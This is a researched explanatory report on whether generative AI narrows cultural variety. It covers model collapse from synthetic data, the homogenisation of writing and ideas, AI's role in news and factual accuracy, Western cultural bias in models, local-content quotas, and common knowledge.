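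By 2026 the dispute had moved to how much human data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse when machine-made data fully replaces human data, and argues that keeping even 1% human data changes this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% machine-made data can stop a model from improving as developers give it more data. Both can be true, because the 1% claim is about errors that build up over generations of models.

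Accumulating machine-made data alongside human data can still harm models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much machine-made data gives a worse model than training on human data alone.

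### When each copy favours the common

The estimate of trillions of models assumes that each one copies frequencies faithfully. The models people use don't, because sampling settings and post-training make common answers more common. In the earlier example, half the ballads in the collection are piano ballads. A model trained on that collection and sampled at a temperature of 0.5 produces 66% piano ballads. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output and is sampled at the same temperature, the third model produces 98%.

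The table shows where this process settles if each training set also includes new human ballads in the original proportions.

| Human share of each training set | Piano ballads in the training set | Piano ballads in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 10% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Including human data keeps the output from becoming completely uniform, but it doesn't restore the lost variety. In this example, a small share of machine-made data does little harm, while an even split between human and machine-made data makes the output almost uniform. The temperature is an assumed value, and developers have ways to counter the bias. But the narrowing can matter even without a long chain of models. One line of Olmo models lost most of its variety in a single round of learning from other models' answers, and the image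 and caption loop that Elgammal discusses narrowed without any retraining.

Developers could keep the human share high more easily if they could tell which work people made. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies require a developer to control the loop, know which model generated the data or have labels for it. None of these conditions holds for a page taken from the open web, where AI text is now common. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies already hold large stores of older text. Those stores preserve that older writing, but they can't contain a genre that musicians invent in 2026.

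### What people keep after the AI is gone

The table also assumes that human songwriters will keep writing as they do now. If they start to write like the models, new human work will show the same narrowing.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the habits last. Every day for a week, 61 university students each listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a product-design problem. Nobody had ChatGPT on the first and last days, but 31 students, chosen at random, had it on the five days between. Thirty days later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

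With ChatGPT, the students' ideas were more novel and more useful, but this advantage had largely disappeared by the seventh day. The similarity between their ideas lasted longer. The table shows the average embedding similarity of the lists of uses.

| Day | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
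| 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap on day 30 was a little under half the average gap while the students were using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that people kept giving AI-like answers after they lost access to it.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, whereas a gap caused by a fading habit should shrink. The day-30 result also rests on one three-minute task about one object, with about 30 people in each group. A lasting effect is plausible, because people remember ideas they have seen, but the experiment needs repeating with more people and several tasks.

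### Machine habits in everyday writing

Words typical of AI writing are becoming more common in news articles. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages. The 20 words most characteristic of AI writing became more frequent in 26 of those languages, and the average increase was 15.1%.

A rise in AI-associated words in news articles could mean that journalists have absorbed the vocabulary, or that models wrote or edited more of the articles. The second explanation must account for some of the rise, since newspapers already publish AI-written articles. Unscripted speech, such as live interviews and phone-in programmes, would be a better test, because a speaker who uses such a word there has probably absorbed it. Researchers would still have to rule out words that were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

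The same doubt applies to a much larger study of written English. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news, academic papers and political speeches. Variation in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and the language kept getting less complex as people used AI more, though the overall meaning of the texts did not change. The researchers also had language models edit writing by people who had filled in a personality questionnaire, which made the writers' traits harder to work out from the text. This shows that AI editing removes personal style, but not that people write any differently when they work without it.

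### Does it change how people think?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that these models make people's reasoning more alike, as well as their writing style. In their account, models learn the most common ways of writing and reasoning, training reinforces them, and people then adopt them. What people write then becomes training data for later models.

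Older technologies also spread standard ideas. Sourati and colleagues think language models differ because textbook readers still have to understand a method and adapt it, while a chatbot supplies the finished argument. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant built to favour one side. The writers tended to adopt its position, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

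They also worry about groups that have to solve problems. Varied guesses help because individual errors partly cancel out:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

If 110 people attend a concert and three friends guess 80, 100 and 150, their average is right, although each friend is wrong. If all three ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer of 100, each guess is off by only 10, but so is the average. As with the AI-assisted stories, each person does at least as well as before, but the group does worse.

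The evidence for this argument is strong for text that people write with AI, but much weaker for how they think when they work alone. The experiment on opinions used a deliberately slanted assistant, so it shows that a model can change people's opinions, but not that ordinary models are making people agree. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed users for long enough to know how their memory and reasoning change, or whether any change is reversible. They also accept that some standardisation is useful, because it makes communication easier and can reduce prejudice against people who write in non-standard dialects.

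### Recombining standard material

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, accepts that AI narrows expression but argues that this can lead to new ideas. Specialists in different fields often can't use each other's work because they describe it differently. If AI puts everything into a common form, an architect in Seoul can take a support system from a design in Berlin, and a screenwriter can put science-fiction characters into the structure of a Western. Ghafouri therefore predicts that variety will fall at first, then recover as people combine standard pieces across fields.

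If AI makes ideas usable across fields, it can reduce the number of ideas and still increase the number of ways to combine them. Suppose ten fields have 100 ideas each, and people combine ideas only within their own field. That gives 49,500 possible pairs. If AI halves the number of ideas but makes all of them usable everywhere, the remaining 500 give 124,750 pairs. If only 200 ideas remain, they give 19,900. In this example, the number of pairs rises as long as about a third of the ideas survive. Ghafouri similarly argues, without numbers, that moderate standardisation helps, but extreme convergence destroys the pieces that people need to combine.

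The pairs are useful only if somebody tries them and keeps the good ones. Ghafouri expects no recovery where people accept what the model gives them, and many do. In the sales-pitch trial, even people rewarded for originality typically copied most of their text from the chatbot, though less than those rewarded for quality. Incentives can therefore move people towards the behaviour the theory requires, but only part of the way.

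Ghafouri says the theory would fail if novelty kept falling without recovering, or rose at once without a dip. But the theory sets no deadline for the recovery, so a supporter could describe any decline as the early part of the U-shaped curve. A fairer test would fix a field and a date in advance, then count the new combinations that people adopted.

### What would tip the balance

A steady supply of new work that developers can identify as human would favour variety, as would training that rewards rare but good answers. Work would tend to become more uniform if machine-made material took over the training data while models kept favouring common answers. People who copy a model's answer add to this uniformity, both for their readers and for the next model trained on what they publish. Using the answer as raw material for their own work restores some variety.

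The most important question is how much people's own habits change, because that determines whether new human work can still correct the models. Researchers could test this by asking heavy AI users and people who rarely use it to write unaided every few months for several years. Random assignment would be best, since people who avoid AI may have differed from the start, but few people would give up these tools for that long. A more practical study would ask some regular users, chosen at random, to write their first drafts alone, then compare how varied their unaided work is with that of other regular users a year later.

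## News: which topics and facts people still share

If one person reads a left-wing paper and another a right-wing one, both may know that the government plans to raise fuel tax, and they can argue about it.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in 1972, after asking undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched the amount of coverage each issue got in the media they used. The match alone doesn't prove that the coverage came first, because editors also follow what voters care about. Coverage affects whether people think about a tax rise, though it may not settle what they think about it, so a society can share topics even when it disagrees about them.

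Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue in *Narrowing the Horizon* that search engines, recommenders and users' own posts broke up the mass media's power to set the agenda, and that a few language models could concentrate that power again.

AI can change what people share in three ways. Newsrooms can use it to rewrite one story for many outlets, which changes the text but usually not the topic. Chatbots and search engines can answer a reader's question in place of an article, which changes the facts the reader gets. A service can tailor the news to each reader, and if it picks the topics as well as the wording, people may no longer share even the topics.

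### How many people get news from AI

Few people rely on chatbots for news, but use is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute saw no rise in the US. The difference may come from the questions, since Haner's figure includes occasional users and the Reuters Institute counted weekly ones.

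Many more people see AI-written text in search results. Seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*), and 77% come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The 77% figure covers all kinds of searches, not only those for news. For many searches about breaking news, Google shows a row of articles and no AI summary, so a summary is more likely to supply the background to a story than the first report of it.

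Google users who got an AI summary in March 2025 were less likely to click on links to other websites (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*), and therefore less likely to read an article that somebody else had also read. The evidence on chatbots is less clear. In the survey reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they regularly click through to original sources, so almost half of the chatbot news users say they often or always do so.

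### When AI rewrites the same story

News agencies already supply many outlets with the same copy, so people who read different papers may see the same sentences as well as the same topics. Outlets now also use AI, which wrote at least part of about 9% of the American newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues examined.

Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated news outlets using AI to rewrite one another's stories. They sorted 104,761 articles that Danish news organisations published online in 2022 into 9,267 topics, then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with AI rewrites of others on the same topic. They ran the simulation on all the articles, many of which drew on the national news agency, Ritzau, and again on a more varied set that excluded the articles relying on Ritzau.

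All three language models made the full collection more varied and the other collection more uniform when they rewrote single articles. The table shows the average embedding similarity of articles on the same topic when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote half of them under two different instructions.

| | All Danish articles | Without agency-based articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI rewriting | 0.838 | 0.762 |
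| AI writes a news-agency summary | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| AI edits as little as possible | 0.839 | 0.827 |

If ten outlets run the same agency report almost word for word, rewriting one copy makes it less like the other nine. But if ten reporters have each written their own account, and AI replaces one account with a rewrite of another, the collection loses an independent account and gains a close variant of one it already had.

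The extra variety comes partly from the main prompt, in which the researchers told the models to restructure and expand the article. When they stopped asking for a different text, roughly half of the effect disappeared. The variety may also shrink as rewriting continues. In a longer simulation, half of the articles were due for replacement in each round, and AI could rewrite its own earlier work. Similarity fell to 0.809 after one round but rose to 0.821 after three. By then 77% of pairs were two AI articles, which resemble each other more than they resemble human ones.

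Texts can also become more varied while sharing fewer facts. Johansen and Baumann gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 1,700 Ritzau reports that journalists had adapted for their own outlets. The model left out 25.4% of the names of people, places and organisations, while the journalists left out 11.8%. If two outlets adapted the same report and dropped names independently, about 78% of the names would appear in both versions if journalists adapted it, but only 56% if the model did. In practice both outlets would probably cut the same minor names, which would narrow the gap. Across the simulations, the settings that increased variety the most also tended to drop the most names and numbers.

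### Which claims and solutions models mention

When people ask a model instead of reading articles, the range of facts they can encounter depends on what the model tends to say. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this range for 27 models on 155 topics, such as the Berlin Wall and free speech. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of claims with the entropy-based formula.

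Every model made a narrower set of claims than the first 40 web pages Google returned for each topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. The gap has been closing, with newer models more varied than older ones in three of the four families tested. Models with access to search results were also more varied, with roughly 1,600 claims compared with 940 for those without it.

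These totals describe what a whole population could learn, but hardly anybody reads forty pages on one topic. If most people open only the top result, they read the same article, so search users can have more in common than chatbot users even when search offers more variety.

Peter and colleagues compared eight families of openly available models before and after post-training to see which ideas the models gained and lost. They gave each model 64 versions of a request to state, in one sentence, the best concrete solution to the climate crisis, and repeated each version 50 times. They then sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

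After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the largest post-trained models as for the smaller models before post-training. Peter and colleagues describe this as almost 50 times more likely, but a 45-fold increase in odds can be a much smaller increase in frequency. If the smaller models mentioned renewable energy in 20% of their answers (odds of one to four), 45 times those odds would mean the largest models mentioned it in 92%, less than five times as often.

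Some topics became less common in one set of models and more common in another. Four commercial models, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the openly available models did. They also favoured carbon pricing, but mentioned political and economic change even less than the open models did.

Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes, which could narrow the range of policies that people think possible. But when they repeated the test on poverty and homelessness, post-training raised mentions of universal basic income, a large political change, and cut mentions of reforms to renting and pensions. Because a post-trained model follows instructions more closely, the word "concrete" in the requests may have steered it towards solar panels and away from a new economic system. The models also answered without searching the web, and a chatbot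 that reads recent coverage might give a different mix of policies.

### How accurate the answers are

The best chatbots are now reliable on simple facts about the day's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about new BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and GPT-5 got 85.0%. In a separate one-day test without answer options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. When a question contained a subtle false detail, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model.

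Two people who ask different chatbots the same question will both get the correct fact about half the time if each chatbot has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent. Some errors were not independent. In Hindi, where accuracy was lowest at 79%, chatbots from different companies often made similar mistakes because they relied on English pages. For example, a Hindi BBC article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources put it at 10–12%. Two users could therefore agree on a figure that differs from the one in the story they asked about.

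Journalists who judged whole answers found more problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in October 2025, staff at public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The EBU and BBC reported a significant problem in 45% of answers, most often in the sourcing. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot that passes a multiple-choice test can still credit a claim to the wrong newspaper.

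The AI summaries shown above search results seem less reliable than chatbots at debunking at least some kinds of false stories. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries did worse than the chatbots. More people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news.

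### A common source or a separate version for each reader

If most people came to rely on a few models, those models could become a common source, as national television once was. The climate study supports this, because post-training moved models from several companies towards the same solutions. The evidence on current events is more mixed. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on different sources for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI companies' use of its articles. But chatbots can give the same facts from different sources. GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC and answered most questions about its stories correctly.

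The same model can also give people different answers. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, but some changed from day to day, and some presented outdated information as current.

Deliberate tailoring could separate readers further. The Decoder warns that highly personalised answers could fragment public debate, though they could also show people more perspectives. So far, people mostly use chatbots for help with stories they have already seen. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions and 34% ask for summaries. The 35% who ask for the latest news, which leaves the choice of topics to the chatbot, are about 3.5% of everyone surveyed.

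Feeds and search engines have taken over more of that choice than chatbots have. The Reuters Institute (2026) reports that social media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. A 2025 Pew survey, cited in PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026), found that 36% of Americans turn first to a news organisation they prefer when a big story breaks. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* puts the 2018 figure at 54% and reports that only 1% now turn first to a chatbot. Pew changed the answer options between the two surveys, so the size of the fall is approximate.

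The two outcomes can also occur together. Suppose a million people ask about a new climate law, and each gets a differently worded answer that recommends renewable energy. As with the hundred private songs, audience overlap is zero, but everyone has met the same idea and could argue about it, even without knowing what the others were told.

Readers would share even less if services also chose each reader's topics. Suppose a day has 20 important stories and a service briefs each reader on five. If everyone gets the same five, any two readers have five stories in common. If the service picks five at random for each reader, they have 1.25 in common on average. Putting the same two leading stories in every briefing and choosing the other three at random raises the average to 2.5 and leaves most of each briefing for personal interests.

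## Which cultures the convergence favours

In tests on music, essays and survey questions, generative models pulled work mostly towards styles and attitudes common in English-language material, and often towards American ones.

### How an imbalance in the data grows

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. Training data taken from the web therefore includes far more about American weddings, jokes and court cases than about Bengali ones.

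Sampling settings enlarge the imbalance when a request doesn't mention a culture. Suppose a music collection is 60% pop, 30% rock and 10% ghazal, a South Asian form of sung poetry. At a temperature of 0.5, a model trained on it would answer requests for "a love song" with pop 78% of the time and with a ghazal 2% of the time. Asking for a ghazal avoids this, but the model learned from fewer ghazals and probably uses patterns from better-known music where its knowledge of the form is incomplete.

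Post-training can add to the effect because many of the example answers start out in English. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) read the technical reports of language models built in India for *Fluent but Foreign* and found that almost all of the models had learned to follow instructions from examples translated from English, or from a small amount of local text. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites the same criticism of many Arabic models. Translated examples keep their original assumptions, so a Hindi version of advice on planning a Thanksgiving dinner still teaches a model about Thanksgiving.

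### Regional music that sounds like pop

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested how well music generators handle styles from 79 countries. They had Google's Gemini turn the profiles of about 9,300 artists into short style descriptions and lyrics. For one Turkish band, the description specified Turkish folk, Sufi and Anatolian rock music with satirical lyrics. Four commercial generators (Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion) then made about 73,000 songs, which the team compared with 93,000 real recordings.

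One of their two measures, the Fréchet Audio Distance, treats the embeddings of each collection as a bell-shaped cloud. For a single feature such as tempo, it comes to

distance = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

If real ghazals average 80 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 20, and generated ones average 90 with a standard deviation of 10, the distance is (90 − 80)² + (20 − 10)² = 200. It rises when generated songs miss the style or are too uniform. The other measure, the Kernel Audio Distance, compares the collections without assuming a bell curve.

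Both measures were lowest for North America and Europe and highest for Africa and southern Asia. With one of the three embedding models, the kernel distance for sub-Saharan Africa was 1.7 to 3 times the distance for North America, depending on the generator. A country's wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. K-pop scored almost as well as mainstream genres, while Australian pub rock and soukous, a Congolese dance music, scored badly. Genres with large online audiences did best.

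The team then checked whether the generated songs in the six worst-scoring regional genres were closer to real songs of the same genre or to real pop and rock. Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock in five of the six. Suno's opera and ghazals were closer to pop than to real opera and ghazals.

These are the worst cases, so they don't show how far regional music drifts in general. The team reports a strong bias towards mainstream genres in only two of the four generators, Mureka and Suno. The embedding models may also represent soukous less accurately than rock, which would make the distances measured for soukous less reliable. The generators date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer versions may do better.

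### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of each group, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

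The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less (0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). To find the direction of the shift, the researchers compared AI-assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. AI moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations and Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Texts in all groups were similar in length, so the error that *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* describes probably doesn't explain these results.

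The leave-request emails changed most. A program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right for 83% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with its help. Leave requests rarely mention food or festivals, so the AI must have affected style as well as subject matter.

The assistant's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas. There is little evidence that this changed what Indians chose to write about, since 3 of 24 chose Christmas without AI and 5 of 36 chose it with AI. Their descriptions changed more clearly. Without AI, one person's account of Diwali included worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. AI-assisted accounts had more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

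The researchers also conclude that AI made Americans more efficient than Indians, but their own figures support this only in a narrow sense.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
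| Texts in which the writer changed an accepted suggestion | 64% | 59% |

The two groups saved similar amounts of time. Americans scored higher when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they had accepted, but that measure lowers people's scores for accepting suggestions. Two people who both write 0.4 words a second score 0.1 if they accepted four suggestions and 0.05 if they accepted eight. The evidence is clearer that Indians relied on the tool more and had to correct it more often.

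In *Fluent but Foreign*, texts that Indians wrote with Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than texts written with GPT-4o (similarity of 0.575 against 0.559). When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still described food with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The unaided and GPT-4o groups were the same size as in the earlier experiment and may be the same people, so this isn't necessarily an independent replication.

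AI drafts can also make American writers more deferential. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a boss in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an apologetic, deferential AI draft. Compared with writing alone, Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer polite and indirect phrases per 100 words with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the deferential draft. Drafts that suited the writer's own culture changed the count by about 0.5 or less.

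The researchers picked the drafts for maximum contrast, so everyday tools probably have smaller effects. The tool's default style still matters a great deal because people kept at least 85% of the AI text on average. That style depends on the language of the prompt. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more deferential emails when the prompt was in Japanese. A Japanese office worker who writes in Japanese therefore has some protection against convergence that an Indian who writes in English lacks.

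### How models answer surveys about values

Haslett and colleagues gave ten American and ten Chinese models two surveys that social scientists use to compare countries, then checked the answers against those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, this tilt was weaker in the Chinese models, but only by about a tenth. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the tilt a little.

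On the other survey, which covers moral intuitions, most of the tilt came from questions about avoiding harm. Americans and the models rated harm avoidance much higher than Chinese people did. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may explain it, and that some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American ones. They can't test either idea because the companies don't publish their training data.

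The tilt is not universal. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which Chinese and American models each reflected some of their home culture's values. The study analysed longer, open-ended answers, which may reveal differences that ratings on a scale miss.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how far such results can be trusted by placing models from the United States, Europe and China on a map of countries' values. All ten models that gave enough answers landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries are, rather than the survival half. An Arabic-focused model refused too many questions to be placed. But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are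 from each other. The general Western tilt is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim that a model is "closest to Sweden" is not.

Models built for a region don't reliably reflect its views. *Fluent but Foreign* found that six Indian-built models matched Indian survey answers no better than six global ones did. With a plain prompt, the United States was closer to India on the values map than any of the Indian-built models were. Some of the models' answers matched neither country. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 53% of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, and 63% of Americans said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M, an Indian-built model, chose "very bad" 98% of the time. Its answers were further from Indian opinion than Americans' answers were, and they showed almost none of the disagreement found in both countries.

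Models can often describe a culture better than they reflect it by default. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4. Asking in the local language barely changed how well the models' answers matched real ones, or made the match slightly worse. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer cut its average distance from real answers by about a fifth. However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found a significant effect of language, so the effect's size probably depends on the models and the method.

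Asking a model to play a person from a particular country has limits too. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Role-play brought the models closer to each country's people, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) found that models misrepresented the religious views of Asian minorities even where they matched majority opinion on broad social questions. Defaults that match a country better could therefore still favour its most visible groups.

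### Streamlining, exchange or adaptation

Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture in Norway, expects these tendencies to wear away local stories. The Center for Digital Narrative's *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives* quotes her warning of "the streamlining of human expression into the patterns of the largely American content" that the systems are trained on. Her example is *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical that most Norwegians know. She says it supports the Norwegian justice system's preference for rehabilitation, whereas Disney villains are punished at the end.

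The experiments support Rettberg's account of what models do, but they don't show that Norwegians now encounter fewer Norwegian stories. Parents can still buy the book and theatres can still stage the musical, and the early years of mass streaming made national music charts less alike even though American songs were easy to stream. Her concern is most pressing when people ask a model for "a bedtime story" and accept whatever it writes, because the model then determines which culture the story comes from.

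In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argued more hopefully that trade makes countries more alike while giving each person more variety. If two countries have ten musical styles each and none in common, trade gives listeners in both access to all 20. Cowen also pointed out that trade supplies artists with materials, such as the oil drums that Trinidad's steel bands made into instruments.

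In the writing experiment, Indian and American texts became more alike, and so did texts within each country, so the loss of difference between countries brought no gain in variety within them. But the experiment measured what people wrote, while Cowen was concerned with what they could buy. A listener in Oslo can now request a ghazal in seconds, but whether that widens her choice depends on how close the result is to a real ghazal, and Suno's ghazals were closer to pop.

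Writers on hybrid culture, such as Néstor García Canclini and Marwan Kraidy, argue that people mix imports with local forms and read their own meanings into them, so imports don't simply replace local culture. For *The Export of Meaning* (1990), Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz showed the American soap opera *Dallas* to groups from several communities. Arab viewers in Israel mostly retold the plot, Russian immigrants looked for the producers' message, and Americans talked about the characters' motives.

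French rap and the Indonesian character Tung Tung Tung Sahur are both hybrids of this kind, in which somebody adapted an import to local use. In the writing experiments, people changed little when given a finished draft. Japanese writers kept 87% of the direct draft and 90% of the deferential one, so they resisted the foreign style only slightly.

### Local-content quotas

Governments have long tried to protect local culture by reserving space for it. Canada has required radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian music since 1971. Since 1996, France has required 40% of the popular songs that radio stations play to be in French. European Union law requires European works to make up at least 30% of the catalogues of video-on-demand services.

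The effect of such rules is hard to isolate. Ferreira and Waldfogel's *Pop Internationalism*, a study of charts in 22 countries since 1960, found that people's preference for domestic music grew sharply in the 2000s, and suggests that radio quotas may explain part of the rise. But German artists do well in their country's streaming charts without a binding radio quota. In 2006, South Korea halved the number of days on which cinemas had to show Korean films. The films' share of admissions fell at first, then returned to about half for most of the 2010s. Quotas may help an industry get started, but these cases suggest that they aren't always necessary once it has an audience.

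Quotas can also narrow what people hear. Some French stations met theirs by repeating a few French hits. In 2016 France changed the law so that, if the ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of a station's French-language plays, the excess no longer counts towards the quota. Repetition raises audience overlap, so the old rule may have given French listeners more songs in common but less variety.

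AI makes catalogue quotas easy to satisfy without helping local artists. A service that had to fill 30% of its library with local works could generate thousands of them in an afternoon. Quotas on airplay or prominent recommendations are harder to fill this way, because the service loses listeners whenever it gives a slot to a weak song.

Any quota also needs a definition of "local". A language rule would accept a French song from a generator that had learned mostly from American pop. Authorship rules have caused trouble even without AI. In 1991 most of the songs on an album by the Canadian singer Bryan Adams failed Canada's test for local content because he had written them with a foreign producer. Regulators would now have to decide whether a song counts as Canadian if someone in Toronto typed the request and an American company's model wrote the music.

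## What shared media does for trust, identity and collective action

Local-content quotas are based on the idea that a country benefits when its people know the same songs and films. One possible benefit is that people can act together more easily, because they know what others have seen and can guess what they will do. Researchers have found that shared media can strengthen national identity, but also that it can contribute to mass violence and draw people away from local groups.

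### Knowing what others know

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) starts from coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do too. For example, someone might join an anti-government protest if enough people will be there to make arrests unlikely.

People may fail to act together even when a message reaches all of them. Chwe imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation for a drink. Each colleague would like to go, but only with the other, and they must decide separately whether to get off. If the man at the back can't tell whether the woman at the front heard, he stays on. He also stays on if he sees her look up but doesn't think she has seen him, because she may believe he missed the shout and stay on herself.

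The two colleagues lack common knowledge. Each heard the invitation, but common knowledge also requires each to know that the other heard it, to know that the other knows this, and so on. In Good Authority's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe credits the definition to the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell, who both published it in 1969. He recalls that when he was a student in the 1980s, most people who studied collective action were interested in free riding, where people leave the work to others and still enjoy the result. In a coordination problem, by contrast, people who would gladly take part may stay at home because each expects the others to do the same.

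Nobody works through an endless chain of "she knows that I know", but people may not need to if they recognise a public announcement as a special kind of situation. Thomas and colleagues (2014) tested this by offering pairs of people a risky chance to coordinate for a larger reward. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told them both or each had learned the payoffs separately.

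Chwe uses the idea to explain why rituals take the forms they do. Someone who hears a phrase repeated can be more confident that others heard it too. People who sit in a circle can see one another paying attention, and a group dance is disrupted as soon as somebody stops. A popular television programme works in a similar way, because its viewers know that many others are watching.

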